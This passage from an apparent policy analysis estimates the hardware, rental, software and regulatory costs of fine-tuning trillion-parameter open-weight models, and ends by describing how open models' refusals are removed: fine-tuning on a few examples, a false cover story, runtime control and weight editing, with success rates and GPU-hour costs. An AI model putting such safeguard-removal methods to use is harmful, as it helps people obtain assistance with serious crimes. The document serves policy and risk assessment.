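Disks remain far cheaper than memory. A fast 4 TB drive that cost $390 in 2024 now costs $1,100, according to Burke and colleagues. That is about $0.28 per gigabyte, less than a hundredth of the price of server memory. But disks are slower than memory, and Yuan and colleagues put such drives at 5–14 GB a second. They suggest that adding disk storage to MegaTrain could eventually make trillion-parameter training possible on ordinary computers, but they didn't build or test it.

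The idea is plausible for LoRA. The original weights don't change, so the computer only has to read them, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass in each update. At 10 GB a second, reading Kimi K3's 1.56 TB twice takes about five minutes. With 8,192 tokens in each update, as in KVCache-AI's run, a million tokens would require about 11 hours of reading. An RTX 3090 at its measured speed would need about five hours for the arithmetic, much of which could happen during the reading.

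Full fine-tuning is slower because every update also rewrites the weights and the optimizer state. Each update would read about 16 bytes per parameter and write 14, even if the program used each gradient immediately instead of saving it. At 10 GB a second, an update would take 34 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 (20 TB) and more than two hours for Kimi K3 (84 TB). A hundred updates would take a little over two days for DeepSeek-V3 and about ten days for K3. The drives to hold K3's data would cost about $11,000, compared with $1.6 million for enough host memory to hold it.

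These times are best cases, since consumer drives often slow down during long writes and an interruption could waste days of work. The estimates still matter for someone who has little money but can let a computer run for weeks. For that person, the lack of memory may make the job slower but not impossible, provided that someone writes software that can stream a model of this size efficiently.

### Training without gradients

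Another approach avoids the backward pass. The program nudges all the trainable numbers slightly in a random direction, runs a batch, and measures the error. It then repeats the batch with the numbers nudged in the opposite direction. If the first nudge gave the lower error, the program moves the numbers a little in that direction. This approach never calculates gradients, so it needs no stored activations and can work without Adam's averages. Training therefore takes little more memory than running the model.

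The memory saving is largest for full fine-tuning. With 16-bit weights, the memory needed would fall from 16 bytes per parameter to about 2, or from 10.7 TB to 1.3 TB for DeepSeek-V3. LoRA would save much less because the fixed weights take up most of its memory.

However, gradient-free training usually needs many more updates, because each pair of runs shows only whether one random direction was better or worse, while a backward pass shows how to adjust every trainable number. This is a serious drawback on a machine that takes minutes for each update. If the model has 4-bit weights, rounding would also erase most of the small nudges unless the program applied them to separate LoRA matrices.

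### Pooling home computers

People could also combine their GPUs over the internet. The usual method of sharding a model would be far too slow, because each computer has to fetch all the weights for every pass. At 100 megabits a second, a fairly good home upload speed, sending DeepSeek-V3's 1.3 TB of 16-bit weights once would take about 30 hours.

Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, because the weights stay where they are. At 4 bits, three of DeepSeek-V3's layers take about 18 GB and fit on a 24 GB card, so 21 computers could hold all 61 layers. Each would send its neighbour 14 KB per token, or 14 GB for a million tokens, which takes about 19 minutes at the same upload speed. The backward pass sends a similar amount in the other direction. Kimi K3 would need about 93 computers, because each layer takes about 16 GB and only one fits on a card.

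For a small LoRA job, home internet connections could carry the data. Keeping the pool working would be harder. Each batch must pass through every computer in turn, so one slow machine delays all the others, and one that goes offline stops training until another loads its layers. The organiser must also find enough people willing to help who won't send back false results. Buying 21 suitable computers instead, at Zhu and colleagues' price of $2,000–5,000 each, would cost $42,000–105,000, about as much as the single workstation with a terabyte of memory.

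## Does renting make ownership irrelevant?

For a single fine-tuning job, renting is far cheaper than owning. The host memory in a private DeepSeek-V3 machine costs $60,000, which would rent a node of eight H100s for about 16 weeks, and a small job takes hours. A managed training service, which runs the machines for the customer, charges about $5 to train a trillion-parameter model on a million tokens. But a renter depends on a company that may have no GPUs free, may ask who the customer is, and can close the account.

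### What a renter can get

Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A newcomer with a credit card will probably pay closer to the advertised price. Newer GPUs cost much more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 in late November. The B200 and B300 prices are also approximate, since the two measures of the H100 price differ by more than a quarter.

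Marketplaces list some single GPUs for far less. On 3 December, the GPU with the lowest price per gigabyte in *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* was a 192 GB MI300X at $0.50 an hour. Felafax fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on eight GPUs of this type, but they were all in one server. Eight cheap GPUs in different buildings would lack the fast links that training needs. Marketplace prices also fluctuate. In one week of November, the cheapest A100 listing in overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* doubled to $0.53.

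Customers who rent bare machines install their own software, so memory, not the rental company, limits which models they can train. This table shows which models fit on different rentals for LoRA training. An asterisk marks an estimate based only on memory.

| Rental | Approximate price | Large models it can train with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| One B300 | $11 an hour | Llama 3.1 405B at 4 bits* |
| Eight H100s | $22 an hour | Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits, with some offloading |
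| Eight H200s | $28 an hour | Kimi K2 Thinking at 4 bits |
| Eight B200s | $76 an hour | Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at their native precision |
| Eight B300s | $87 an hour | Kimi K3 at 4 bits* |
| 24 linked H100s | $66 an hour | DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits |
| Managed service (Tinker) | $3.72–4.84 per million tokens | DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.6 |

The H200 price comes from an individual who paid $3.50 to rent one GPU in early 2026, so it may be out of date. Llama's weights take 209 GB at 4 bits, which leaves about 80 GB on the single B300. By Snowflake's figures, the LoRA matrices and the activations for a short example would need a little over 50 GB, so they should fit.

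### Training without a machine

A managed training service keeps the model loaded on its own GPUs. The customer sends training examples, and the service splits the model across machines and does the calculations. Thinking Machines runs one called Tinker, which it opened to everyone in December 2025, when it also added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Customers can also send test prompts to a model during training to see whether the training is working.

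By April 2026, Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* also included DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5. The company added its own model, Inkling, in July (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)).

The cloud company Beam (2026) lists Tinker's prices from 17 July 2026. Training on a million tokens costs $3.72 for DeepSeek-V3.1, $4.84 for Kimi K2.6 and $6.60 for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The Qwen model is the smallest of the three and the most expensive, so larger models don't always cost more. Training Kimi K2.6 on a million tokens twenty times would cost about $97.

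Tinker's price is probably this low because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so several customers' jobs can share one loaded copy of the model. The price still looks high enough to cover the computing. At the H100 transaction price, $4.84 buys about 1.8 GPU-hours, roughly 20 times the GPU time needed for the arithmetic with a model that has 32 billion active parameters.

Reinforcement learning costs more because the customer also pays for the text the model generates. Generating text with Kimi K2.6 cost $5.49 per million tokens, up 50% from the price before 17 July. LMSYS's mathematics run on Kimi K3 generated at most 16 million tokens. Generating and training on that many tokens with K2.6 on Tinker would cost about $165, plus a charge for the prompts. The LMSYS run took 768 GPU-hours on GB300s, which would cost about $8,300 at the B300 price. K3 is nearly three times as large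 as K2.6, but most of the cost difference probably comes from time spent waiting, testing and loading, which customers who rent whole machines have to pay for.

### The bill for a million tokens

Someone who rents a node pays for every hour, whether or not the GPUs are training. The table below shows the estimated cost of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B with LoRA on eight H100s at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The training time comes from Snowflake's run on the same hardware, which took 9.6 GPU-hours per million tokens.

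| Item | Hours on the node | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading 810 GB | 4.8 | $105 |
| Loading the model | 1 | $22 |
| Ten failed attempts, each with an hour of loading and half an hour of training | 15 | $329 |
| The successful training run | 1.2 | $26 |
| Total | 22 | $482 |

At the advertised price of $3.53, the total would be about $620. Storage would add a little more.

The successful run accounts for only 5% of the bill. Failed attempts account for two thirds, but their number, ten, is a guess. Someone who had done the job before might have none, which would reduce the total to about $150. Downloading the files while renting only one of the eight GPUs would save about $90 more.

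The download and loading times come from *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*, an account of experiments on Kimi K2.5. Its author, a former quantitative trader, had worked in AI safety for a little over a month and had help from an AI coding assistant. The download took about an hour on a weekday and 3.5 hours on a weekend. The table uses the slower speed, assuming K2.5 is about the size of Kimi K2 Thinking. With standard code, unpacking the weights would have taken more than an hour each time the model started.

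The newcomer spent $650. Running the model took five H200s, which together cost $18 an hour, so $650 would have paid for 36 hours. Much of the preparation needed only one GPU, at $3.50 an hour. The author estimated that repeating the work with the finished code would cost at most $150. These experiments didn't involve fine-tuning, so the close match with the Llama estimate is partly a coincidence. But the account is good evidence that an individual without a cluster can rent enough hardware for a trillion-parameter model, and that most of the cost of a first attempt goes on learning how to do it.

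A first attempt on Kimi K3 would cost more. If it also took 22 hours, renting eight B300s would cost about $1,900. A small group with a few thousand dollars could afford that but would have little left for a second project.

Renting also changes the economics of full fine-tuning. An owner wants to use as few GPUs as possible, but a renter pays the same for 100 GPUs for one hour as for one GPU for 100 hours. Training Hermes 3 took 2,086 GPU-hours on 128 H100s, which would cost about $5,700 at the October price. On the minimum of 56, training would take about 3,800 GPU-hours and cost $10,400 because offloading is less efficient, so the larger cluster would have been faster and cheaper.

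Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 on 700 H100s would cost about $1,900 an hour. The calculations for a small job take seconds, but the other steps are expensive at that rate. Saving one full checkpoint would take 75 to 90 minutes at the speed Applied Compute started with, and would cost $2,400–2,900.

### Quotas, shortages and linked nodes

Renting at these prices is possible only if the machines are available. Large cloud companies set quotas on how many GPUs of each type an account may use. Before using the AWS recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a customer must ask AWS to raise the quota, which can take up to 24 hours (HKU SPACE AI Hub). That delay is minor for someone prepared to spend weeks on a project, but a refusal would be a bigger obstacle, and it seems more likely for a new account with no spending history.

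Demand for GPUs is also very high. According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), NVIDIA said on its November earnings call that cloud providers were running at full capacity. The rental price of a B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch, and customers were renewing multi-year contracts for the older H100 generation at twice the original price. DoNews also reports that NVIDIA requires new overseas cloud contracts to devote at least 51% of their service to customers outside China. A language model wrote the DoNews brief, so its details are less certain than a reporter's would be. EconoTimes also found that H100 and H200 prices were rising in late November.

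Higher rental prices make little difference for a small job. If H100 prices doubled, the Llama job would still cost under $1,000. Shortages are a bigger problem for anyone who needs several nodes at once, because the nodes have to be free at the same time and share a fast network.

Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on H100s takes several nodes unless the weights are compressed to fewer than 8 bits each. The rental company Runpod recommends about 24 H100s in one cluster, connected by InfiniBand, a fast type of network. It also recommends shared storage so the customer doesn't have to download the model again each time the cluster restarts.

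Mistakes cost more on a cluster too. An error that appears three hours into a run wastes about $200 on 24 GPUs, compared with $8 on one GPU, so Runpod advises customers to test their settings on a much smaller model first.

Storage can tie a renter to one place. The newcomer's copy of Kimi K2.5 was on storage connected to one group of eight H200s. If other customers had taken those GPUs, the newcomer would have had to wait or download the model again somewhere else.

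Newer nodes reduce the need for clusters. SphereLab's software trains LoRA matrices for the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight B200s, which rent for about $76 an hour. That is only slightly more than Runpod charges for 24 H100s, the setup for a model less than half the size. Full fine-tuning of the largest models still needs hundreds of linked GPUs. A customer who wants that many usually has to talk to a sales team and sign a contract, which gives the provider a chance to ask what the machines are for.

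### What a provider can see

A company that rents out bare machines knows the customer's account details, payment method and network address. It also knows which GPUs the customer used, for how long, and how much data moved in and out. It doesn't normally read the files on the machine, which the customer controls. Training a model to answer medical questions looks the same to the company as training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, because both involve a large download, a few hours of heavy GPU use and a small file of results.

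Providers' terms of service commonly forbid illegal activity, malicious software and attacks on other computers. These terms let a provider close an account after it learns of misuse, but do little to help it detect that misuse. They may not cover safeguard removal, since customers have ordinary reasons to change what a model refuses. The AWS guide to fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1 mentions updating the model's guardrails as one reason for fine-tuning.

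A managed service gets much more information about what the customer is doing, because the customer has to send it the training examples. The service could scan them for dangerous material, test the finished model, and withhold it if it now complied with requests for help with serious crimes. It can also record the test prompts the customer sends during training.

Screening of this kind would make mistakes. A security company training a model to analyse malicious software may send examples that look much like an attacker's, and a strict filter would block both. The service also can't see how anyone uses the tuned weights once a customer has downloaded them. Tinker allows such downloads, according to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*.

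Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes hosted fine-tuning as one possible stage in releasing a model, along with monitored access and vetting people who work on defences. A developer would widen access only as the evidence supported it. Hosted fine-tuning could be a strong control in the early stages, because nobody outside the company would have the weights, but it becomes much weaker after release. Inkling's weights were already on Hugging Face when Axios reported that customers could fine-tune it on Tinker, so anyone could also train the model on other machines, where Thinking Machines could not monitor the training.

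### Rules for identifying customers

Governments have considered "know your customer" rules for cloud computing, similar to those that require banks to check who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

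The reporting requirement doesn't appear to have taken effect. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). The bill would have had little purpose if providers already had to report such misuse.

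American export controls cover the shipment of advanced chips, but the government said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the export-control law. The Commerce Department could then regulate a foreign person's use of American chips over a network if it decided that the use posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill does not itself require identity checks, but a provider would need to know which customers were foreign to comply.

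The House passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's page on the bill. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has a companion bill from December 2025. The House bill was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule on 19 November 2026, before the Senate acted. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company covered by the rule. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo,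 including China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s.

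Every H100 job in the earlier sections falls below that threshold, including full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 at its minimum of 560 H100s. A data centre could still cross the threshold if its other customers' use counted towards the same total. But the rule is part of a wider American effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier models need, and a single node of H100s is about a hundredth of the threshold.

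The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres that already provide significant computing power to the companies in question have 90 days to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may change.

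A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 already makes customer checks a condition of selling certain American chips to companies in China. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

One argument for such rules is that renting and buying hardware should be treated consistently. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, said that adversaries should not be able to avoid export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". Another argument is specific to safeguard removal. Because the weights are free to download and people with little money don't own the hardware, the rental company may be the only business that deals with them directly. If it knows who they are, investigators have somewhere to start after an attack, and some people may not take the risk.

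Identity checks, however, cost money and reduce privacy for a great many legitimate customers, including students and small companies. Providers subject to strict rules could lose business to foreign competitors. Compliance can also take considerable work. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several data centres to work out whether the government would count their sites as one, and to consider separating the computing they provide to the affected customers. Industry and American allies protested against an earlier and broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and the government announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule.

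A threshold that spares ordinary customers would miss a $500 fine-tuning job, because any threshold low enough to include that job would apply to everyone who rents a node for a day. Even with the lower threshold, the provider of a bare machine would learn the customer's name but not what the training was for.

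## Is the software a harder obstacle than the hardware?

For a small fine-tuning job on a very large model, getting the software to work can cost far more than renting the GPUs. In early 2026, the AI company Workshop Labs changed only its code and raised the speed of training Kimi K2 Thinking on one node of eight H200s from 125 to 6,660 tokens a second. But code costs almost nothing to copy, so one team can remove this obstacle for everyone by publishing a version that works.

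### Four faults on one node

Workshop Labs began with training software from Hugging Face. The weights of K2 Thinking would fill only about half of the node's GPU memory, so LoRA training should have fitted easily.

When the engineers loaded the model, the software began compressing weights that Moonshot AI had already compressed to 4 bits. This step was unnecessary, and it is slow with a trillion parameters. The software also spread the weights unevenly across the GPUs. An even split would put about 74 GB on each 141 GB GPU, but a job fails if any one GPU runs out of memory, even when the others have space.

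LoRA matrices then couldn't be attached to the 4-bit experts, because LoRA software normally works with ordinary 16-bit matrices and the experts' weights were packed in a different format. Finally, the software expanded the experts to 16 bits for each calculation, as QLoRA does, but never freed the expanded copies. All the experts together take about 2 TB at 16 bits, almost twice the node's memory, so no run could get through the whole model.

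The engineers eventually got the model to train at 364 tokens a second, but each token cost six to nine times as much as on a managed service. They had to leave the experts, which hold about 98% of the parameters, untrained. That probably limited what the model could learn, since Thinking Machines found that LoRA performs worse when applied only to the attention layers.

### Fifty times faster on the same GPUs

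The team then wrote its own training software. One member, posting as addiefoote8 on the discussion site Hacker News, said they started from PrimeRL, Prime Intellect's open-source training package. They added support for Kimi and checked the results against Moonshot AI's hosted version of the model. The first version trained at 125 tokens a second, about a third of the speed of the patched Hugging Face software.

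The main problem was FSDP, which made each GPU assemble every layer in full, including all 384 experts. The engineers added expert parallelism, which moves the tokens instead. This and many other optimisations brought the speed to 6,660 tokens a second.

This table shows the training time and rental cost at each speed, assuming $28 an hour for the node:

| Software | Tokens a second | One million tokens | One billion tokens |
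|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop Labs' first version | 125 | 2.2 hours, $62 | 93 days, $62,000 |
| Patched Hugging Face software, experts untrained | 364 | 46 minutes, $21 | 32 days, $21,000 |
| Workshop Labs' later version | 6,660 | 2.5 minutes, $1.17 | 42 hours, $1,170 |

Slow software is a serious handicap when a job involves a billion tokens but hardly matters when it involves a million. In a small job, getting any version of the software running costs more than the training. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needed two weeks, the labour would cost $8,000, nearly 400 times the $21 for the training run.

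According to addiefoote8, the later version was cheaper per token than any training service, including Tinker. The table supports this, since Tinker charged $4.84 per million tokens for Kimi K2.6 in July. But Tinker's customers don't also pay for downloading and loading the model. The later version still had room to improve, since at 6,660 tokens a second, each GPU does useful arithmetic at only about a quarter of the speed Meta measured while training Llama.

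Public software for training models of this size already existed, but mostly for people with more hardware. For example, the trainer in LMSYS's open-source pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking kept 16-bit weights, which don't fit on one H200 node. Prime Intellect provides a single command that starts training GLM-5.1 on 28 nodes. Someone with one node therefore needed more memory-efficient software than someone with 28, because a large cluster has enough spare memory to run software that wastes a good deal of it.

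### Holding back the code

Workshop Labs planned to publish its software within a week or two, after checking whether it would help people misuse biology. Another member of the team wrote in the discussion with addiefoote8 that the question was whether training code that ran 50 times faster on relatively small GPU set-ups would seriously "democratize dangerous bio capabilities". The team expected that it would not. It is unclear what the team found or whether it ever released the code.

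Such a check is reasonable, because free software that works on one rented node would save a determined actor weeks of engineering. The increase in speed probably matters less than having software that works at all, since even the first version, at 125 tokens a second, could train on a million tokens in just over two hours. Holding back one package also achieves little if others publish something similar. SphereLab's Orbit, for instance, can already train Kimi K2.6 on one node.

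### Why each new architecture reopens the gap

Software written for one model often works for its successors if they keep the same design. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* (2026) notes that K2.5, released in January, and K2.6, released in April, share the original K2's architecture, including its 61 layers and attention method. Much of the work for K2 therefore remained useful for a year.

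Kimi K3 ended this continuity in July. LMSYS explains that K3 differs from earlier models in several ways, and that each change broke something in the existing software.

The biggest change is in attention. In K2, every attention layer keeps a record of all earlier tokens and adds each new one to it. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers use KDA, which keeps a summary of fixed size and overwrites it at every token. This makes very long texts practical, but it interferes with the usual way of splitting a text across GPUs. Megatron, NVIDIA's training software, gives each GPU one piece from near the beginning of the text and one from near the end. This evens out the work, because later tokens have more earlier text to attend to. But a KDA layer needs a continuous stretch of text, since each summary depends on the one before it, so LMSYS's engineers had to rearrange the text around every KDA layer.

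K3 also saves the outputs of earlier attention layers for later layers to use. Pipeline parallelism normally passes one array of numbers from each group of GPUs to the next, with no place for these saved outputs. The engineers packed the saved outputs and the usual data into a single array before sending it and unpacked it on arrival, so they didn't have to change Megatron.

K3 also changed the experts. It first compresses each token to 3,584 numbers, and the experts process this shorter version using a new activation function, the step between an expert's matrix multiplications. None of the existing GPU programs for running experts worked without changes. The new activation function also caused the wasted activation memory in Applied Compute's run. Feng and Bertoncini wrote that the company had to redesign parts of its training system for K3.

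New designs can also cause trouble when the experts are unchanged. During reinforcement learning, small rounding differences can lead the generator and the trainer to pick different experts for the same token. A common remedy is to record the generator's choices and reuse them in the trainer. GLM-5.2 also selects which earlier tokens its attention layers read, and Fireworks AI's *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service* explains that recording all these selections is impractical. The company instead made the generator and trainer calculate in exactly the same way. Fireworks sells this infrastructure as a service, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. The problem doesn't arise in supervised fine-tuning.

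### Faults that don't cause a crash

A program can also train the model incorrectly without crashing. LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, so at first the modified model behaves exactly like the original. If a fault keeps the trained matrices from reaching the generator, the generator still produces sensible text from the original model, and the engineers may use hours of GPU time before they notice that nothing has improved.

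LMSYS built several checks for this before working on its K3 training run. In one, the trainer and the generator scored the same fixed text after every update. If the two scores moved together, the new matrices were affecting the generator's output. Confirming that the data had arrived would not have been enough, because the generator might have received the matrices without using them.

The engineers also ran the same text through different arrangements of GPUs and compared every intermediate result and gradient. The results of the same arithmetic on two sets of GPUs can differ in the last digit, so the engineers couldn't require an exact match and first measured how large these harmless differences were. Someone without this experience might not know the tests are necessary.

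### Support on launch day

LMSYS released its K3 software on the day the weights came out. Its engineers had worked with Moonshot AI and NVIDIA, so they could solve these problems before the public had the model. The software included the LoRA training that LMSYS used for its run on 64 GPUs.

Moonshot also published some of its own tools with the weights. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* lists MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentENV. Judging by their names, the first two are for expert parallelism and the new attention layers, which are among the hardest parts for outsiders to write. Developers have a commercial reason to release such tools, since few people will adopt a model that their software can't run.

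A published design is much less useful than working training software. One GitHub project rebuilt K3's architecture from Moonshot AI's technical paper, and its code can describe the full 2.8-trillion-parameter model or run a 20-million-parameter version on a laptop. According to its documentation, training on a cluster is out of scope. The project could help someone understand K3 or test changes on the small version, but they would still have to write the software that divides the full model among GPUs.

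The software support available on launch day also suits large set-ups better. LMSYS's trainer expanded K3 to 16 bits, while the cheaper job on eight B300s would need a trainer that keeps the experts at 4 bits and handles K3's new layers. People who can't write one can pay for a managed service. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* presents the switch to K3 as a one-line change in the customer's code. Well-funded companies use such services too. Willison quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5 on Fireworks' platform.

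### Is this just ordinary engineering?

Some engineers who read about Workshop Labs' difficulties replied that dealing with such problems is part of a research engineer's job. They argued that getting new models to run was much harder before shared libraries and ready-made software environments existed, and that some breakage is normal in a field that changes this quickly.

They are right that none of the four faults required a scientific discovery. An organisation that already employs people who train large models would see fixing them as a few days or weeks of routine work. But the objection only holds if such a person is available. An individual with $500 for GPUs may not have the experience to tell a slow program from a broken one. Hiring someone who does could cost many times the rental bill, and that person might ask what the model is for.

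The size of the model makes ordinary bugs more expensive. A fault that appears only when the full model is loaded has to be investigated on a rented node, at $28 to $87 an hour. Experienced engineers avoid much of this cost by testing on a smaller model with the same kinds of layers, as Patronus AI did with its five-layer version of GLM. Such a test can catch an incompatible LoRA format or a duplicated set of weights, but it may miss problems that appear only at full size, such as running out of memory or slow communication between machines.

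Everyone who modifies K3 needs access to enough memory, but only one person has to solve each software problem if that person shares the solution. The software obstacle is therefore greatest just after an unusual model is released, and it shrinks as people publish their code. A determined actor who can't write the code may only have to wait for someone else to publish it.

### Coding agents as engineers

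Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, could shorten that wait. In *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*, the newcomer who worked on Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 describes using one based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was very good at fixing faults that stopped the program with an error, but poor at noticing faults that only wasted time or money.

The clearest example involved unpacking the model's 4-bit experts. The agent didn't treat the slow standard routine as a problem. It considered unpacking several experts at once only after the newcomer asked whether it had to do them one at a time. It also ignored GPU memory limits until the newcomer raised them. The newcomer concluded that the agent couldn't have done the job alone, but would probably have done it well with a detailed specification.

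By this account, an agent of that generation could have dealt with some of Workshop Labs' faults. Running out of GPU memory stops a program with an error, and trying to attach LoRA matrices to an incompatible format probably does too. The needless compression would have been harder to catch, because the program would only have seemed slow to start.

People can partly correct this weakness by giving the agent a number to improve. In March 2026, Willison wrote about hobbyists using "autoresearch" loops to find ways to run very large models on Macs. In such a loop, an agent changes a program, measures the result, keeps the change if it helps and tries again. If the target is speed, the agent can no longer overlook a slow step. Willison also reports that Daniel Isaac got K2.5 running at 1.7 tokens a second on a Mac with 128 GB of memory, about a fifth of the size of the weights. These efforts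 involved running models, but the same kind of loop could measure training speed or memory use.

Agents can also train small models from start to finish. The biology company Phylo reports that its agent, Biomni, rebuilt a protein model with six layers and trained it from scratch on 4.19 billion tokens, on an A100. At the reported speed, this would take about five hours. In 91 minutes, the agent also designed, trained and tested a 70-million-parameter model for predicting how the body handles drugs. The model beat the leading entry on one of 22 benchmarks and came close on others. Phylo sells Biomni and chose the examples, but they cover most steps in an ordinary training project. They don't include dividing a model among GPUs, which caused much of the trouble with Kimi.

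Kimi K3 itself has completed longer engineering tasks. Neurohive reports that K3 designed and verified a prototype chip for running language models in 48 hours without human help. The design met its area and timing limits in simulation. Chip design suits an agent because software can check each stage, and software can also check much of the work of writing a trainer. An agent could compare its results with those of a known implementation, as Workshop Labs did with Moonshot's hosted model, and run tests like LMSYS's after every change.

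None of these examples shows an agent building a trainer for a trillion-parameter model on its own. But they suggest that the newcomer's experience is now a poor guide to how much expert help a person needs. Agents have improved considerably since Opus 4.6 and can now start from published code for K2 and K3, which contains many of the solutions the newcomer had to find.

People with harmful aims can get the same help. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models. The developers of some of these models had left dangerous pathogen sequences out of the training data. The models are much smaller than Kimi K3, so modifying them takes far less hardware, and lack of skill is a larger part of the obstacle.

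## Does removing safeguards take as much hardware as retraining?

Removing a model's refusals by editing its weights takes far fewer GPUs than full fine-tuning, because it needs little more memory than running the model. But it doesn't always take less GPU time. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours to edit the refusals out of GLM-5.3, slightly more than Nous Research used to fully fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B for Hermes 3.

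### Why one behaviour takes less

A few examples can be enough to remove a model's safeguards, because refusing is a narrow behaviour and the model often already has the knowledge to answer the requests it refuses. Teaching a model medicine, by contrast, means supplying a lot of new information. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, cites two experiments from 2023. In one, fine-tuning on ten examples removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model for a few dollars. In the other, LoRA on a single GPU cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1%, for less than $200.

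A tiny dataset shortens the computation, but full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 would still need 44.8 TB of memory.

Weight editing takes much less memory than full fine-tuning because the machine doesn't have to store gradients, optimizer state, or activations for a backward pass. It needs only the weights, which take 2 bytes or fewer per parameter instead of the standard 16 for full fine-tuning. Fully fine-tuning GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, would take 12 TB of memory, or 86 H200s. Running it at 8 bits takes about 755 GB, which fits on one node of eight H200s.

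LoRA on 8-bit weights would need almost as little memory as editing, so editing's advantage is mostly in software. Workshop Labs lost its time working with a trainer that couldn't handle compressed experts. Editing mainly needs software that runs the model, which developers make sure is available on launch day.

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 open models on servers with eight H200s each. Full fine-tuning of the largest, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, would need about 15 such servers. The whole study took about 600 GPU-hours, or about $2,100 at $3.50 per GPU-hour. The researchers work for Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model to help with authorised hacking tests.

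### What Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), Anthropic tried each of three techniques 50 times. A false cover story, which requires no change to the model, worked in 64% of attempts. A second technique, available only to someone who controls how the model runs, worked in 92%. Editing the weights worked all 50 times, which is still compatible with a true success rate of about 94%.

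The edit took about 2,200 GPU-hours, which Anthropic priced at $4,400. Afterwards, the model refused 2–12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a team experienced in such work would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

These prices assume $2 per GPU-hour, which is low. At the October prices for an H100, 2,200 GPU-hours would cost $6,000–7,800 and 600 would cost $1,600–2,100. On a single eight-GPU node, the first would take eleven and a half days and the second about three.

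The necessary computation can have taken very little of that time. By the standard formula, full fine-tuning of GLM-5.3 on a million tokens takes only about 0.17 GPU-hours. Most of the 2,200 hours probably went on trying different edits and running the model on many prompts to test them. The much lower estimate for an experienced team fits this explanation. Editing a model instead of retraining it may therefore save memory but take extra GPU time for trial and error.

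The tests measured whether the model declined a request and whether it could still answer science questions. A model could do well on both and still have become worse at long tasks, such as building a working cyberattack, where a small early mistake can spoil hours of work.

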